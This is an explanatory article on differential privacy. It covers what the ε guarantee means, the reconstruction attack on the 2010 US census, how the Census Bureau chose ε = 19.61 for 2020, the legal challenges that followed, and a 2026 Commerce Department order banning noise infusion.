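# Differential privacy as a regulatory standard, and whether AI rules could set a numerical privacy limit

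## What a differential privacy guarantee says

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on procedures that compute something from people's records and publish the result, such as a count, a set of census tables or a trained machine-learning model. A procedure meets the condition if every possible result is almost as likely with any one person's data as without it. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in a 2006 conference paper, later revised as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2016), and the US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census. A few numbers, chiefly ε (epsilon), set the strength of the guarantee, so a regulator could in principle write a limit on ε into a rule, much as other regulators limit a pollutant in drinking water. Whether such a limit would help depends on what ε measures.

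### Why removing names is not enough

The oldest way to protect people in a published dataset is to delete their names, addresses and identity numbers. This fails because the remaining fields together often identify one person. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by matching a nameless dataset to the public voter roll by sex, zip code and birth date. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports her later finding that those three fields identify 87% of the US population. When Netflix published its customers' viewing histories without names for a programming contest, researchers also identified subscribers by comparing the histories with the Internet Movie Database. According to *The Algorithmic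 Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), the titles of three films and rough viewing dates can be enough to identify someone.

In 2002 Sweeney proposed k-anonymity, a rule that each released record must look the same as at least k − 1 others on chosen attributes. With k = 5, the publisher blurs zip codes and birth dates until every combination covers at least five people, so an attacker with the voter roll finds at least five candidates instead of one. But the rest of the record can still reveal something about the person. Dwork and Roth give the example of an urgent care centre's records for one day, which list only a few diagnoses, so anyone who saw a neighbour go in can narrow down what the neighbour has. The protection can also fail across several releases. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of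 Differential Privacy* that releases can each satisfy such a rule and together expose individual records, much as three equations can determine three unknowns when no single equation would.

Publishing only totals does not help as much as one might expect. Suppose an attacker knows that a Mr X is in a clinic's database, and the clinic answers only questions about large groups. The attacker asks how many patients carry the sickle cell trait and gets 412, then asks how many patients not named X carry it and gets 411. Mr X carries the trait. (The example is Dwork and Roth's, with numbers filled in.)

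Membership inference is a subtler attack that works out from an output or a model whether a given person's data went into it. This does harm whenever being in the data is itself revealing. Even averages can reveal it. Studies that search for the genetic causes of a disease used to publish how common each of several hundred thousand DNA variants was among the patients. Anyone who had a person's DNA could in theory use these averages to work out whether that person was in the patient group, and so had the disease. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by ending public access to the figures.

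### The definition

Each of these attacks combines the release with something the attacker already knew, and no publisher can list what attackers will know in ten years' time. Dwork and colleagues avoided the problem by placing the condition on the procedure that produces the release, with no assumption about who will read it. Call the procedure M, and take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

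Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr stands for probability and e is a constant, about 2.718. The term δ (delta) is a later addition, usually tiny, and can be set to zero for now. The formula then limits the ratio between the probabilities of a result with and without the person's data. At ε = 0 the data makes no difference. At ε = 0.1 it can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely, at ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. Either dataset can be D, so the same factor limits how much less likely the data can make a result.

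The probabilities come only from random choices inside M, so a procedure that always gives the same answer to the same data cannot satisfy the definition unless it ignores the data altogether. Differential privacy is therefore a property of the procedure, not of the published figure. An inspector who saw only the number 413 in a table could not tell whether a differentially private procedure produced it, or with what ε.

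### A noisy count

The simplest such procedure adds random noise to a count. One person joining or leaving the clinic's database changes the number of trait carriers by at most 1. This maximum change is called the count's sensitivity. The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from a distribution that peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, at a rate set by ε. The distribution of the noisy count therefore peaks at the true count. Moving that peak by 1, from 411 to 412, changes the probability density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

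The width of the noise is proportional to 1/ε:

| ε | Standard deviation of the error | 95% of errors are smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.3 |

The amount of noise needed to protect a count does not depend on the size of the database. An error of 30 is tolerable on a count of 41,200 and awkward on 412, but it makes a count of 4 useless. This is why much of the dispute over differential privacy in official statistics concerns small places and small groups.

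If Mr X's attacker repeats the attack at ε = 1, both answers carry noise and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2. The attacker has to judge from that gap whether the true gap is 0 or 1. At ε = 10, the attacker can round both answers to whole numbers and get both true counts about 99 times in 100. The procedure still satisfies the definition at ε = 10, but it no longer protects Mr X from this attack.

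### From ε to an attacker's belief

The e^ε in the definition also limits how much a release can change an attacker's belief about a person. The limit applies to odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. According to Kifer and colleagues, a person's participation changes the odds of a correct guess by a factor of at most e^ε, even if the attacker knows everyone else's full record.

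Suppose that an attacker, had a woman's record stayed out of the data, would put the chance that she has a certain illness at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1 her participation can raise those odds by at most 2.7, and the worst-case belief is about 2.7%. At ε = 4 the factor is 55 and the belief can reach about 36%. At ε = 8 it can reach about 97%. For a starting belief p the general formula, of which *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) gives a derivation, is

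worst-case belief = 1 / (1 + e^(−ε) · (1 − p)/p)

The scale is exponential, so raising ε from 4 to 8 multiplies the odds an attacker can reach by another 55. The result also depends on the attacker's initial confidence, and one who begins at 50% can reach 73% at ε = 1.

These are upper limits, and how often an attacker gets near them depends on the procedure. Kifer and colleagues illustrate this with randomised response, an old survey technique that reports a person's true yes or no with a set probability and the opposite answer otherwise. Suppose the procedure reports twice on whether a person is ill, each time at ε = 1, for a total of 2. If the person is ill, both reports are "yes" 53% of the time, and the attacker's odds that the person is ill rise by the full factor of e², or 7.4. The reports contradict each other 39% of the time, and the attacker learns nothing. Both are wrong the remaining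 7% of the time, which misleads the attacker.

Splitting the same total ε across more and smaller reports makes the worst case very rare. Eighty reports at ε = 0.1 each also add up to 8, but a typical run raises the odds by a factor of about 1.5, which takes the attacker's 1% belief to 1.5%. The attacker reaches 97% only if all eighty reports agree, and the chance of that is below one in 10²². A single report at ε = 8 is true 99.97% of the time, so the worst case is the usual outcome. Two procedures with the same ε can therefore leak very different amounts in practice, which complicates regulating by ε alone.

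Typical leakage is also smaller because the bound allows for an attacker who knows every record except the target's, and most attackers know far less. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026), a paper from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, defends this assumption because a large health insurer may know the HIV status of nearly everybody in a dataset, and information that is scarce today may be easy to get after the release, when nobody can take the figures back. Membership attacks have also succeeded with much less knowledge than the bound assumes.

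### How losses add up

Repeated answers can weaken the guarantee. If the clinic answers the same question 100 times at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time, an analyst can average the answers and cut the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to 0.14. When several differentially private procedures run on the same data, their combined ε is at most the sum of their separate values, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 1. The rule also applies across organisations that don't coordinate. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with overlapping patients, each publishing at ε, where a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε.

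A data holder therefore sets a privacy budget, the total ε allowed across all releases from the same data. Once the budget is used up, the holder has to stop releasing answers from that data. Further calculations on figures already published use none of the budget, because they don't use the original records. The budget does not cover an exact table published from the same records, however, and adding noise to other releases cannot make up for it.

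Simple addition is safe but often far too pessimistic, as the eighty reports showed. Better accounting needs δ, the allowance by which the ε bound may fail. δ caps the probability of a total failure, meaning a result that leaves the attacker certain of the answer. A procedure that picks one person at random out of a million and publishes that person's whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million, so δ has to be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of people in the data. Many people misread δ as the probability that the attacker's odds rise by more than e^ε, an interpretation that Kifer and colleagues call false.

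Most procedures used in practice cannot fail in this way. If the noise follows the bell curve (Gaussian noise), no result gives complete certainty, and the procedure satisfies the definition for a range of (ε, δ) pairs, in which a smaller δ requires a larger ε. Near and Darais give an example in which the same guarantee can be stated as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰, so an ε reported without its δ is not very informative.

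Zero-concentrated differential privacy is a second way of counting, which avoids much of this. It has one parameter, ρ (rho), which limits the whole distribution of the privacy loss and not only its extreme. Like ε, the ρ values of successive releases add up. A count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ costs ρ = 1/(2σ²), and a total ρ converts into ε, for whatever δ one picks, by

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

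Publishing 100 counts, each with noise of standard deviation 10, uses ρ = 0.005 per count and 0.5 in total, which converts to an ε of about 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Converting each count to ε first and then adding gives about 0.49 per count and a total near 49 for the same published figures. The Census Bureau tracked its 2020 privacy loss in ρ, with 2.63 for the redistricting tables. Kifer and colleagues concede that ρ has the drawback of no plain meaning of its own, so it has to be converted before one can tell what an attacker could gain.

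### Whose data, and how much of it

The definition concerns datasets that differ in one person's data. In practice, the data holder chooses the privacy unit, meaning how much data that difference covers. It can be a single record, a day's activity, or everything a person contributed. Near and Darais consider the privacy unit in many ways more important to real privacy than ε.

In their example, a coffee stand sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the stand publishes its total with ε = 0.1 and a single sale as the unit of privacy, the noise has a standard deviation of 14, which easily conceals whether the customer bought one latte more or less. But a rival who knows the other customers' purchases could still tell whether this customer bought fewer than 30 lattes or more than 200, even though the formal guarantee holds for each latte.

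A record-level guarantee protects a person with several records less strongly than a person with one. Changing k records one at a time takes k steps, each of which can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^ε, so the ε for a person with k records can be up to k times the record-level ε. If a dataset is released at a record-level ε of 1, a person with eight records has a guarantee of ε = 8, and the 97% figure above applies to them.

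To protect all of a person's records together, data holders usually cap contributions, for instance by keeping at most k records per person, and then multiply the noise by k. Lowering the cap reduces the noise but discards more data. Some holders apply the cap per day or per month instead, which protects what a person did in that period but not a habit that shows up in every period.

Even when each person has only one record, there are two conventions for which datasets to compare. One compares a dataset with the same dataset minus a record, and the other compares it with a dataset in which one record has been replaced by a different one. Replacing a record is the same as removing one and adding another, so a procedure with ε = 1 under the first convention may have ε = 2 under the second.

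### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy does not stop anybody from drawing conclusions about groups and applying them to individuals. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an attacker knows to be a smoker. A differentially private study shows that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. The study would have shown the same without her data, so under this definition it has not breached her privacy, though her insurer may still raise her premium. Kifer and colleagues defend this distinction with a study of smoking that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972. Its findings bear on the health of every smoker born since, whose data it cannot have leaked. If such inferences counted as breaches, medical research would routinely violate privacy.

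The defence seems right about confidentiality, though it will not comfort people who dislike what the statistics show about their neighbourhood or ethnic group. De Fondeville argues that data protection law draws a similar line, because it regulates the processing of collected personal data and not the spread of general statistical facts. The guarantee also covers only what a data holder releases on purpose, so it does not protect the raw records from theft, whatever the value of ε.

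The definition does not set a value for ε either. The 2006 paper describes ε as a parameter "chosen by policy", and de Fondeville considers the acceptable level of risk a social and political decision that depends on the data, the benefit and the audience. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) finds that there is still no standard way to set ε, and proposes one that starts from the odds an agency is willing to tolerate. It notes that the research literature recommends values below 1 and that practitioners use larger ones.

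## The 2020 United States census: an agency sets its own parameter

The law set no value of ε for the 2020 census, so the US Census Bureau had to choose one. Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census, allows the Bureau to publish statistics that "do not disclose the information reported by" a particular respondent. It also bars any publication that would let a reader identify one person's or one establishment's data. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama quoted both provisions in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) on a challenge to the 2020 method. Neither provision specifies how the Bureau must protect the answers. Before 1990 the Bureau withheld tables that covered too few people. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the locations of some easily recognisable households with those of households elsewhere. It kept the details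 secret because publishing them would have weakened the protection.

In 2010 the Bureau published tables for every census block, the smallest area it uses, protected only by swapping and aggregation. Inhabited blocks had 50 residents on average, and some had one. The Bureau regarded files of individual records as much riskier, so it released only a 10% sample and gave no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. Treating the two differently makes sense only if nobody can reconstruct the records from the tables.

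### Turning tables back into records

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion figures from the 2010 census about 309 million people, or almost 500 per person. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, a team of current and former Bureau staff and outside researchers, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct individual records.

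In some places anyone can do this by hand. One table shows that a block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, who was White. Another shows that this resident was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Together, the tables reveal his full record on these questions, which no single table contains.

For larger blocks, the team wrote every published count as an equation with the records as unknowns and used commercial optimisation software to find whole-number solutions. Two of the tables give the number of males and females in each of 38 age groups in every block, so the solutions could be wrong only about race, ethnicity and exact age within a group.

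But Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that practically infinitely many sets of records fit the same tables, and that each set attaches different identities to the records. The Bureau's team tested this by computing, for each block, an upper limit on the share of records that could differ between any two such sets. An attacker can do the same calculation, since it needs no confidential data. The limit was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, so only one set of records fits the tables there if ages are in groups. Nationally, the limit was 20.1%. Muralidhar's objection therefore fails for those 97 million people and has limited force for the rest.

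The team also compared its records with the original answers from before swapping. About 92% matched on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, and 47% also matched on exact age.

### Putting names to the records

Reconstructed records have no names, so the team simulated an attacker who holds a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. For each person on the list, the attacker looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age, and takes the person's race and ethnicity from that record. One version of the list used data the Bureau had bought from commercial brokers around 2010. Only 37% of its entries agreed with a census response on person, block, sex and age group. The other version used the census responses themselves, to show what an attacker with excellent information could do. With the commercial list, the attacker attached names to 166 million records and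 got race and ethnicity right for 68 million. With the list from census responses, the figures were 268 million and 209 million.

The Bureau had used earlier versions of these results to defend its new method. The worst-case estimate in 2021 was about 180 million correct identifications, or 58% of the population, according to *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

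Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, disagreed. He and a co-author, Van Riper, compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated a random reconstruction from national statistics and found little difference between its results and the experiment's. Francis reached a similar conclusion in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* with an even simpler method, assuming that everybody belongs to the majority race of their block. Francis calls this a "non-attack" because the Bureau intends people to learn a block's majority race from the census.

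Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing does about as well across the whole population, but their reply concerns people who differ from their neighbours. Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Someone who guesses "White" every time is right about the nine White residents, and would have been right about each of them even if that person had never filled in the form. The guess is always wrong for the tenth resident, so an attacker who gets that resident's race right must have learned it from the resident's own response. Differential privacy makes the same distinction between facts about a group and facts that leak from a person's record.

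The team then looked at the 3.4 million people most exposed to such a leak. Each had a race and ethnicity other than the most common one in their block, was the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived in a block with just one possible reconstruction. The table gives the percentage of the attacker's inferences about race and ethnicity that were correct when the attacker used the ideal list.

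| Method | Everyone | Most exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Guess the commonest answer in the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's make-up | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The critics were right that the 58% figure was a poor measure of harm, since guessing would produce most of it. The reply shows a smaller breach, in which an attacker using the ideal list correctly identified 2.3 million of the most exposed people, less than 1% of the population. With the commercial list, the number was 560,000. Some people outside this group were also at risk, and the team did not try to reconstruct households. Household tables might reveal more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but the experiment did not measure how often an attacker would get them right.

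The team also tested other protections on the same 2010 data. When they swapped 5% of households, the attacker was right about the most exposed people 97% of the time, and when they swapped half, 78% of the time. With the differentially private system the Bureau built for 2020, the attacker was right 22% of the time, about as often as by guessing in proportion. This is good evidence against swapping as a defence, though it covers only one type of attack.

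### Noisy counts, then whole people

The Bureau had decided in 2017 that its older methods would not be enough for 2020. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau also required the replacement to fit into its existing data processing. The new system therefore had to produce a file with one row per person, because the Bureau's software for producing tables needs that format.

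The main program, the TopDown Algorithm, works through six geographic levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts (areas of about 4,000 people), block groups and blocks. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program produced the redistricting file, the first detailed release from the 2020 census. States use this file to draw voting districts.

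1. The program counts people of every possible type at each level. For the redistricting file there are 2,016 types, from combinations of housing type, voting age, Hispanic origin and 63 race categories. It also counts broader groups, such as everyone of voting age.
2. It adds random noise to these counts, from a version of the bell curve that gives only whole numbers. The amount depends on the share of the privacy budget that staff have assigned to each count.
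3. It starts with the nation and finds the set of counts that lies closest to the noisy ones, with more weight on the more precise ones and with no count below zero. It then rounds these to whole numbers in a way that keeps the totals consistent.
4. It treats the national result as fixed and repeats the process for the states, which must add up to the nation. Counties must then add up to their state, and so on down to blocks.
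5. It writes out one artificial record for each person, and the Bureau makes its tables from those records.

The Bureau published three kinds of figures without noise: the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters (such as prisons, nursing homes and student halls) in each block. It kept the state totals exact because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. It treated the counts of housing units and group quarters as public because it already publishes such counts so that local governments can help it find missing addresses. The addresses stay confidential. The Bureau did add noise to the number of people living in a prison or a block of flats.

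The adjustment in steps 3 and 4 uses no privacy budget because it works on counts that are already noisy. Abowd and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that an exact total amounts to infinite privacy loss for that figure, and that their accounting ignores this loss, so the stated ε does not cover the exact totals. A state total covering millions of people probably reveals very little about anyone. *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study that worked mainly with reconstructed Texas data, describes the system's overall privacy guarantees as poorly understood.

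### How the Bureau arrived at 19.61

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of Census Bureau officials, was responsible for choosing ε. In September 2019 it set ε = 6 for a first set of demonstration files, split into 4 for data on people and 2 for data on housing. Staff made these files by running the new system on the 2010 responses, so that users could compare the output with the tables they already had. The Census Bureau's *2010 Demonstration Data Products* (2019) records the decision and gives the aim as the lowest ε that would support users' legitimate needs. It adds that the committee would choose the value for the 2020 census itself later.

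Users found the errors in the test files too large. After another round of files in November 2020, the Census Bureau used its newsletter *New DAS Phase* to attribute the remaining errors to the fixed privacy budget used for all the test files, and promised to raise it.

Staff then worked backwards from how the data would be used. States need to know the racial make-up of small areas to comply with the Voting Rights Act, which forbids districts that discriminate against minority voters. The Bureau's target was therefore that, in places with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population should fall within 5 percentage points of its share in the original count at least 95% of the time. Staff searched for the smallest budget that met the target, first for the nation and then for each smaller geographic level in turn. The search took about five months because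 each trial processed the whole country down to its blocks. Staff settled on ρ = 1.095, and in April 2021 the Bureau released demonstration files at that setting, with an announced ε of 12.2.

Users again asked for more accuracy, and on 8 June 2021 the committee settled on ε = 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. The press release on the decision (Census Bureau, 2021) lists the complaints behind the increase. Figures for tribal areas had become worse, counts in racially diverse places had errors in a different direction from counts in uniform ones, and users wanted better data on towns and empty homes. The committee refused a request for nearly perfect figures in every block, saying that no working protection could allow it. Users had asked for a way to judge the decision, and a few weeks later the Census Bureau published charts of the remaining errors in *Disclosure Avoidance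 System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021).

The overall budget more than doubled between the April version and the final one, but the amount for block-level counts, which mainly determines how well an attacker can link a person to a particular block, fell by four-fifths. In April, block-level counts received about half of the ρ for people, or 0.53. In the final version they received 4% of the larger total, or 0.10, and most of the rest went to states, block groups and tracts.

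The committee therefore chose ε mainly to meet accuracy targets. It also considered privacy, but the Bureau's accounts of the decision give no upper limit on the ε it would have accepted. Pathiraja and Reiter propose nearly the reverse method, which starts from the odds an agency will tolerate.

An ε of 19.61 is an extremely weak worst-case guarantee. It allows a person's participation to multiply an attacker's odds by about 330 million, so an attacker with a one-in-a-million suspicion could end up more than 99% sure. The protection in practice is likely to be much better because, as with the eighty small reports in the previous section, the budget is spread over many noisy counts. The attack on the 2010 data supports this, but a reader cannot infer it from the value of ε.

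### One release with several values of ε

The Bureau spent ρ = 2.56 on the tables about people and 0.07 on those about housing. To convert these to ε it set δ at 10⁻¹⁰, which makes ln(1/δ) about 23.03. The formula from the previous section then gives

people: 2.56 + 2√(2.56 × 23.03) = 17.92

housing: 0.07 + 2√(0.07 × 23.03) = 2.61

These add up to 20.52 rather than 19.61 because the Bureau calculated its announced figures with a numerical approximation, which gives slightly lower values than the formula for the same ρ and δ.

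One can also add the two ρ values first and convert once:

people and housing together: 2.63 + 2√(2.63 × 23.03) = 18.19

Summing ρ first gives a lower ε because the largest losses on the two sets of tables are unlikely to occur together, and adding two separate ε values assumes that they do. Abowd and colleagues agree that summing ρ first is more accurate, and explain that the Bureau added the ε values in its public summaries to ease comparison with earlier files. Their paper sums ρ first for the April files and so reports ε = 11.14, while the press release reports 12.2.

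| Files | Total ρ | ε as announced | Formula, then add | Add ρ, then formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 demonstration | 1.095 | 12.2 | 12.96 | 11.14 |
| Final redistricting data | 2.63 | 19.61 | 20.52 | 18.19 |

The value of ε also depends on the choice of δ, rising from 18.19 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ to 19.68 at δ = 10⁻¹². None of these choices changes the published figures or anyone's protection, but a rule that capped ε at 19 would have allowed the 2020 redistricting data under one calculation and prohibited it under another.

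The rise from 6 to 19.61 understates how far the Census Bureau moved from its starting point. The early value used a stricter definition, with δ = 0, and covered many more tables, including detailed ones on age and households. The final value covers only the redistricting file. The same committee later chose the settings for the next major release, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File of May 2023, which used additional privacy budget, so 19.61 is not the ε of the 2020 census as a whole.

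### Errors in small places and voting districts

The noise on a total follows from its share of the budget, which was ρ = 0.213 for the county total. The Bureau compares datasets in which one record has been replaced by another. That change can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, so each count uses ρ = 1/σ², twice as much as in the earlier example. The standard deviation of the noise is then about 2.2 people, and the average error should be about 1.7. When the Bureau ran the final settings on the 2010 responses, the average error was 1.75 people for counties and 1.94 for tracts. Errors of this size are negligible for most purposes, and the census itself misses some people and counts others twice.

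The average error in total population was 16 people for block groups, partly because the program used its own groupings of blocks, which differed from the published ones. For blocks, the average error was 4.85 people, against an average population of about 50.

The block errors are also biased, with small blocks tending to gain people and large blocks tending to lose them. Negative counts are not allowed, so a count of zero can only go up, and because the totals for larger areas are fixed, other counts have to come down. Blocks with housing but no residents typically gained 2 people, and blocks with one to nine residents also tended to gain. Abowd and colleagues trace this bias to the requirement that counts be whole and non-negative, not to the noise. A published table of raw noisy counts would not have the bias, though some of its counts would be negative. The Center Square (2026), a news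 service, cites an analysis by the National Conference of State Legislatures that similarly found that the noise tends to raise rural counts and lower urban ones.

Voting districts are much larger than blocks, and many of the errors cancel when blocks are added together. In tests on 2010 data, the Bureau met its target of 5 percentage points for towns and similar places with as few as about 200 people, although it had aimed for 500. It also met the target for all 73 example districts and areas that the Justice Department had supplied, many of them small. Districts in which a minority group makes up just over or under half the population shifted by only a handful of people, and were as likely to go up as down.

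Outside researchers were less satisfied. In a 2021 study of the effect on redistricting, Kenny and colleagues argued that the system did little to stop inferences about people's race. Abowd and colleagues call this an error because, as in their reply to Ruggles, predicting a person's race from the make-up of a neighbourhood does not depend on that person's own response. This answers the complaint about privacy but does not show that the data are accurate enough, and the evidence for that is in the tests above. Cory McCartan, a statistician at Penn State University, told The Center Square that people who draw districts block by block using racial data can magnify the system's errors, but that other census errors are larger for a whole district.

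Ruggles now argues the opposite, that the Bureau added so little noise that the data are "virtually unaffected". He is right about counties and most of what demographers do with county data, but his claim is harder to accept for blocks. When the Bureau applied its 2020 system to the 2010 responses, using the settings for the larger 2023 release, only 37% of the resulting records matched a real response on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. In blocks with fewer than ten people, 8% did.

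### Alabama's lawsuit

Alabama, Representative Robert Aderholt and two voters sued in March 2021. They argued that the law entitles states to population figures free from unlawful statistical manipulation, and that differential privacy would produce deliberately skewed figures. They also objected to the late delivery of the data. They asked a panel of three federal judges to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy during the case.

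On 29 June the panel refused, mainly because of who was suing and when. The statute that Alabama relied on lets an "aggrieved person" challenge a statistical method in the census. That term covers residents of affected states, members of Congress and the two houses of Congress, and the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama held that it does not cover a state. According to the American Redistricting Project, the court dismissed other claims because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a sufficient injury of their own, or had sued too early. The final data did not yet exist. In a concurring *Memorandum Opinion*, Circuit Judge Newsom (2021) complained that the plaintiffs' account of their claim had "morphed" during the case, apparently to get around such obstacles.

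Alabama Daily News reported that the judges let part of the case go ahead, the claims about the Bureau's decision-making procedure. Alabama's attorney general told NPR (2021) that he would look at the August data before deciding what to do next. The plaintiffs then withdrew, and the court closed the case on 9 September without prejudice, which leaves a party free to sue again (All About Redistricting, *Alabama v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce II (Raimondo)*, 2021). No judge had decided whether adding noise is compatible with the census statutes, or whether an ε of 19.61 is low enough to satisfy Title 13. Another group's 2025 suit did not settle this either, because the plaintiffs dropped their challenge to differential privacy after the court dismissed their first complaint as too late.

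### What the Bureau planned for 2030

In 2025 the Bureau set out how it would choose a method for protecting privacy in the next census, this time starting by comparing methods. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* lists seven principles that a working group drew up for judging them. A good system should allow a meaningful assessment of the risk to people and of the damage to the statistics. It should let the agency focus both protection and accuracy where they matter most, and track risk as releases accumulate. It should also be transparent and feasible.

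The group applied these principles to ten methods of protecting block population totals, including suppression, rounding, three kinds of swapping and artificial data. It concluded that adding noise with a formal privacy guarantee, the family of methods that includes differential privacy, fit the principles best. The policy committee agreed, and also decided to publish exact state totals again.

The committee had not yet settled most of the issues that caused trouble in 2020, including whether to hold more totals exact between the state and the block, how accurate block totals should be, and which algorithm should add the noise. Staff planned to work on reducing errors for small populations and tuning the system more efficiently. They also wanted to explain disclosure risk better and to provide guarantees for particular attributes alongside the overall one, which might have been more informative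 than a single ε. The principles contain no maximum ε, and the announcement does not propose one. The Bureau planned to finish the main decisions by the end of a full rehearsal in 2028, but it withdrew the plan in June 2026 because a Commerce Department order prohibits noise infusion.

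## The 2026 Commerce Department order against statistical noise

Department Administrative Order 216-26, which took effect on 4 June 2026, ended the Census Bureau's plan for 2030. It applies to the statistical products of two Commerce Department agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates gross domestic product. The Secretary of Commerce issued the order as an internal directive, which needs no public draft or comment period.

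### What the order permits

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), as the order is titled, divides the methods of protecting respondents into three categories and ranks them:

1. Coarsening means publishing less detail, for instance by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. The agencies must prefer it for every product.
2. Suppression means withholding values. It is a last resort, for cases where a law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening "would substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of the product.
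3. Noise infusion means modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries. The agencies may not use it for any product.

The order makes accurate and objective information the department's primary goal. It does not apply to data that the two agencies share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Another clause says the order may not be read to conflict with other law, so Title 13 still forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies a respondent. This clause leaves little room for noise, because an agency can nearly always satisfy a confidentiality law by publishing less instead. Before an agency releases each product, its director and the department's lawyers must evaluate the laws that govern that product.

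The definition of noise infusion left it unclear whether some methods were covered. Swapping, for instance, moves real values around without adding random ones. The Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, an internal committee that clears releases, addressed this on 31 July. According to Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, the board counts swapping as noise infusion, and also synthetic data (artificial records) when these are the final protection for a published product. The ban therefore covers swapping, the Bureau's main protection for the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, as well as its main protection for 2020.

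The board still allows some random methods, such as probabilistic rounding, which rounds a number up or down by chance. Rounding to a multiple of 5, for example, turns a count of 413 into 415 three times in five and into 410 otherwise. The error has a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise at ε = 1, so a permitted method can distort a figure more than a banned one. Rounding also protects less reliably, because a published 415 proves that the true count was not 410. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) describes the permitted random methods as leaving the underlying records intact, but adding noise to a finished count also leaves them intact. The board does not allow probabilistic rounding for the 2030 census, and the policy committee that chose ε = 19.61 must approve each use in other products.

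Noise also remains legal in work that the Bureau does not officially disseminate. The acting director explained in the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* that employees may use differential privacy in a journal article if they add a disclaimer that the views are theirs.

### The campaign against the 2020 method

Conservative groups had attacked the Bureau's use of differential privacy for some time before the order. One was the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, who now directs the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). According to Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*, the think tank's August 2025 brief argued that even with a citizenship question on the census form, differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". The brief also argued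 that counting noncitizens moves political power from conservative areas to Democratic ones.

In September 2025 America First Legal, a law group co-founded by the White House adviser Stephen Miller, joined a suit in a federal court in Florida. The plaintiffs wanted the court to declare the 2020 census unlawful, order a new report without differential privacy, and ban the method in 2030. They claimed that the count had diluted the representation of "lawfully enumerated citizens". A three-judge panel ruled that they had sued too late. They filed again, challenging another statistical technique, and on 7 July 2026 the panel dismissed that version two to one, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The dismissal was with prejudice, which bars them from bringing the claim again, and the next day they gave notice of an appeal to the Supreme Court. By then the Commerce Department order had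 already imposed the ban they first sought for 2030.

The claim about seats in Congress is wrong, because the Bureau published the state totals without noise. John Abowd told Talking Points Memo that anyone who says otherwise is lying. The argument about citizenship conflicts with Title 13, which forbids the Bureau to reveal the citizenship status of individuals. A method that prevents readers from learning that status does what the law requires.

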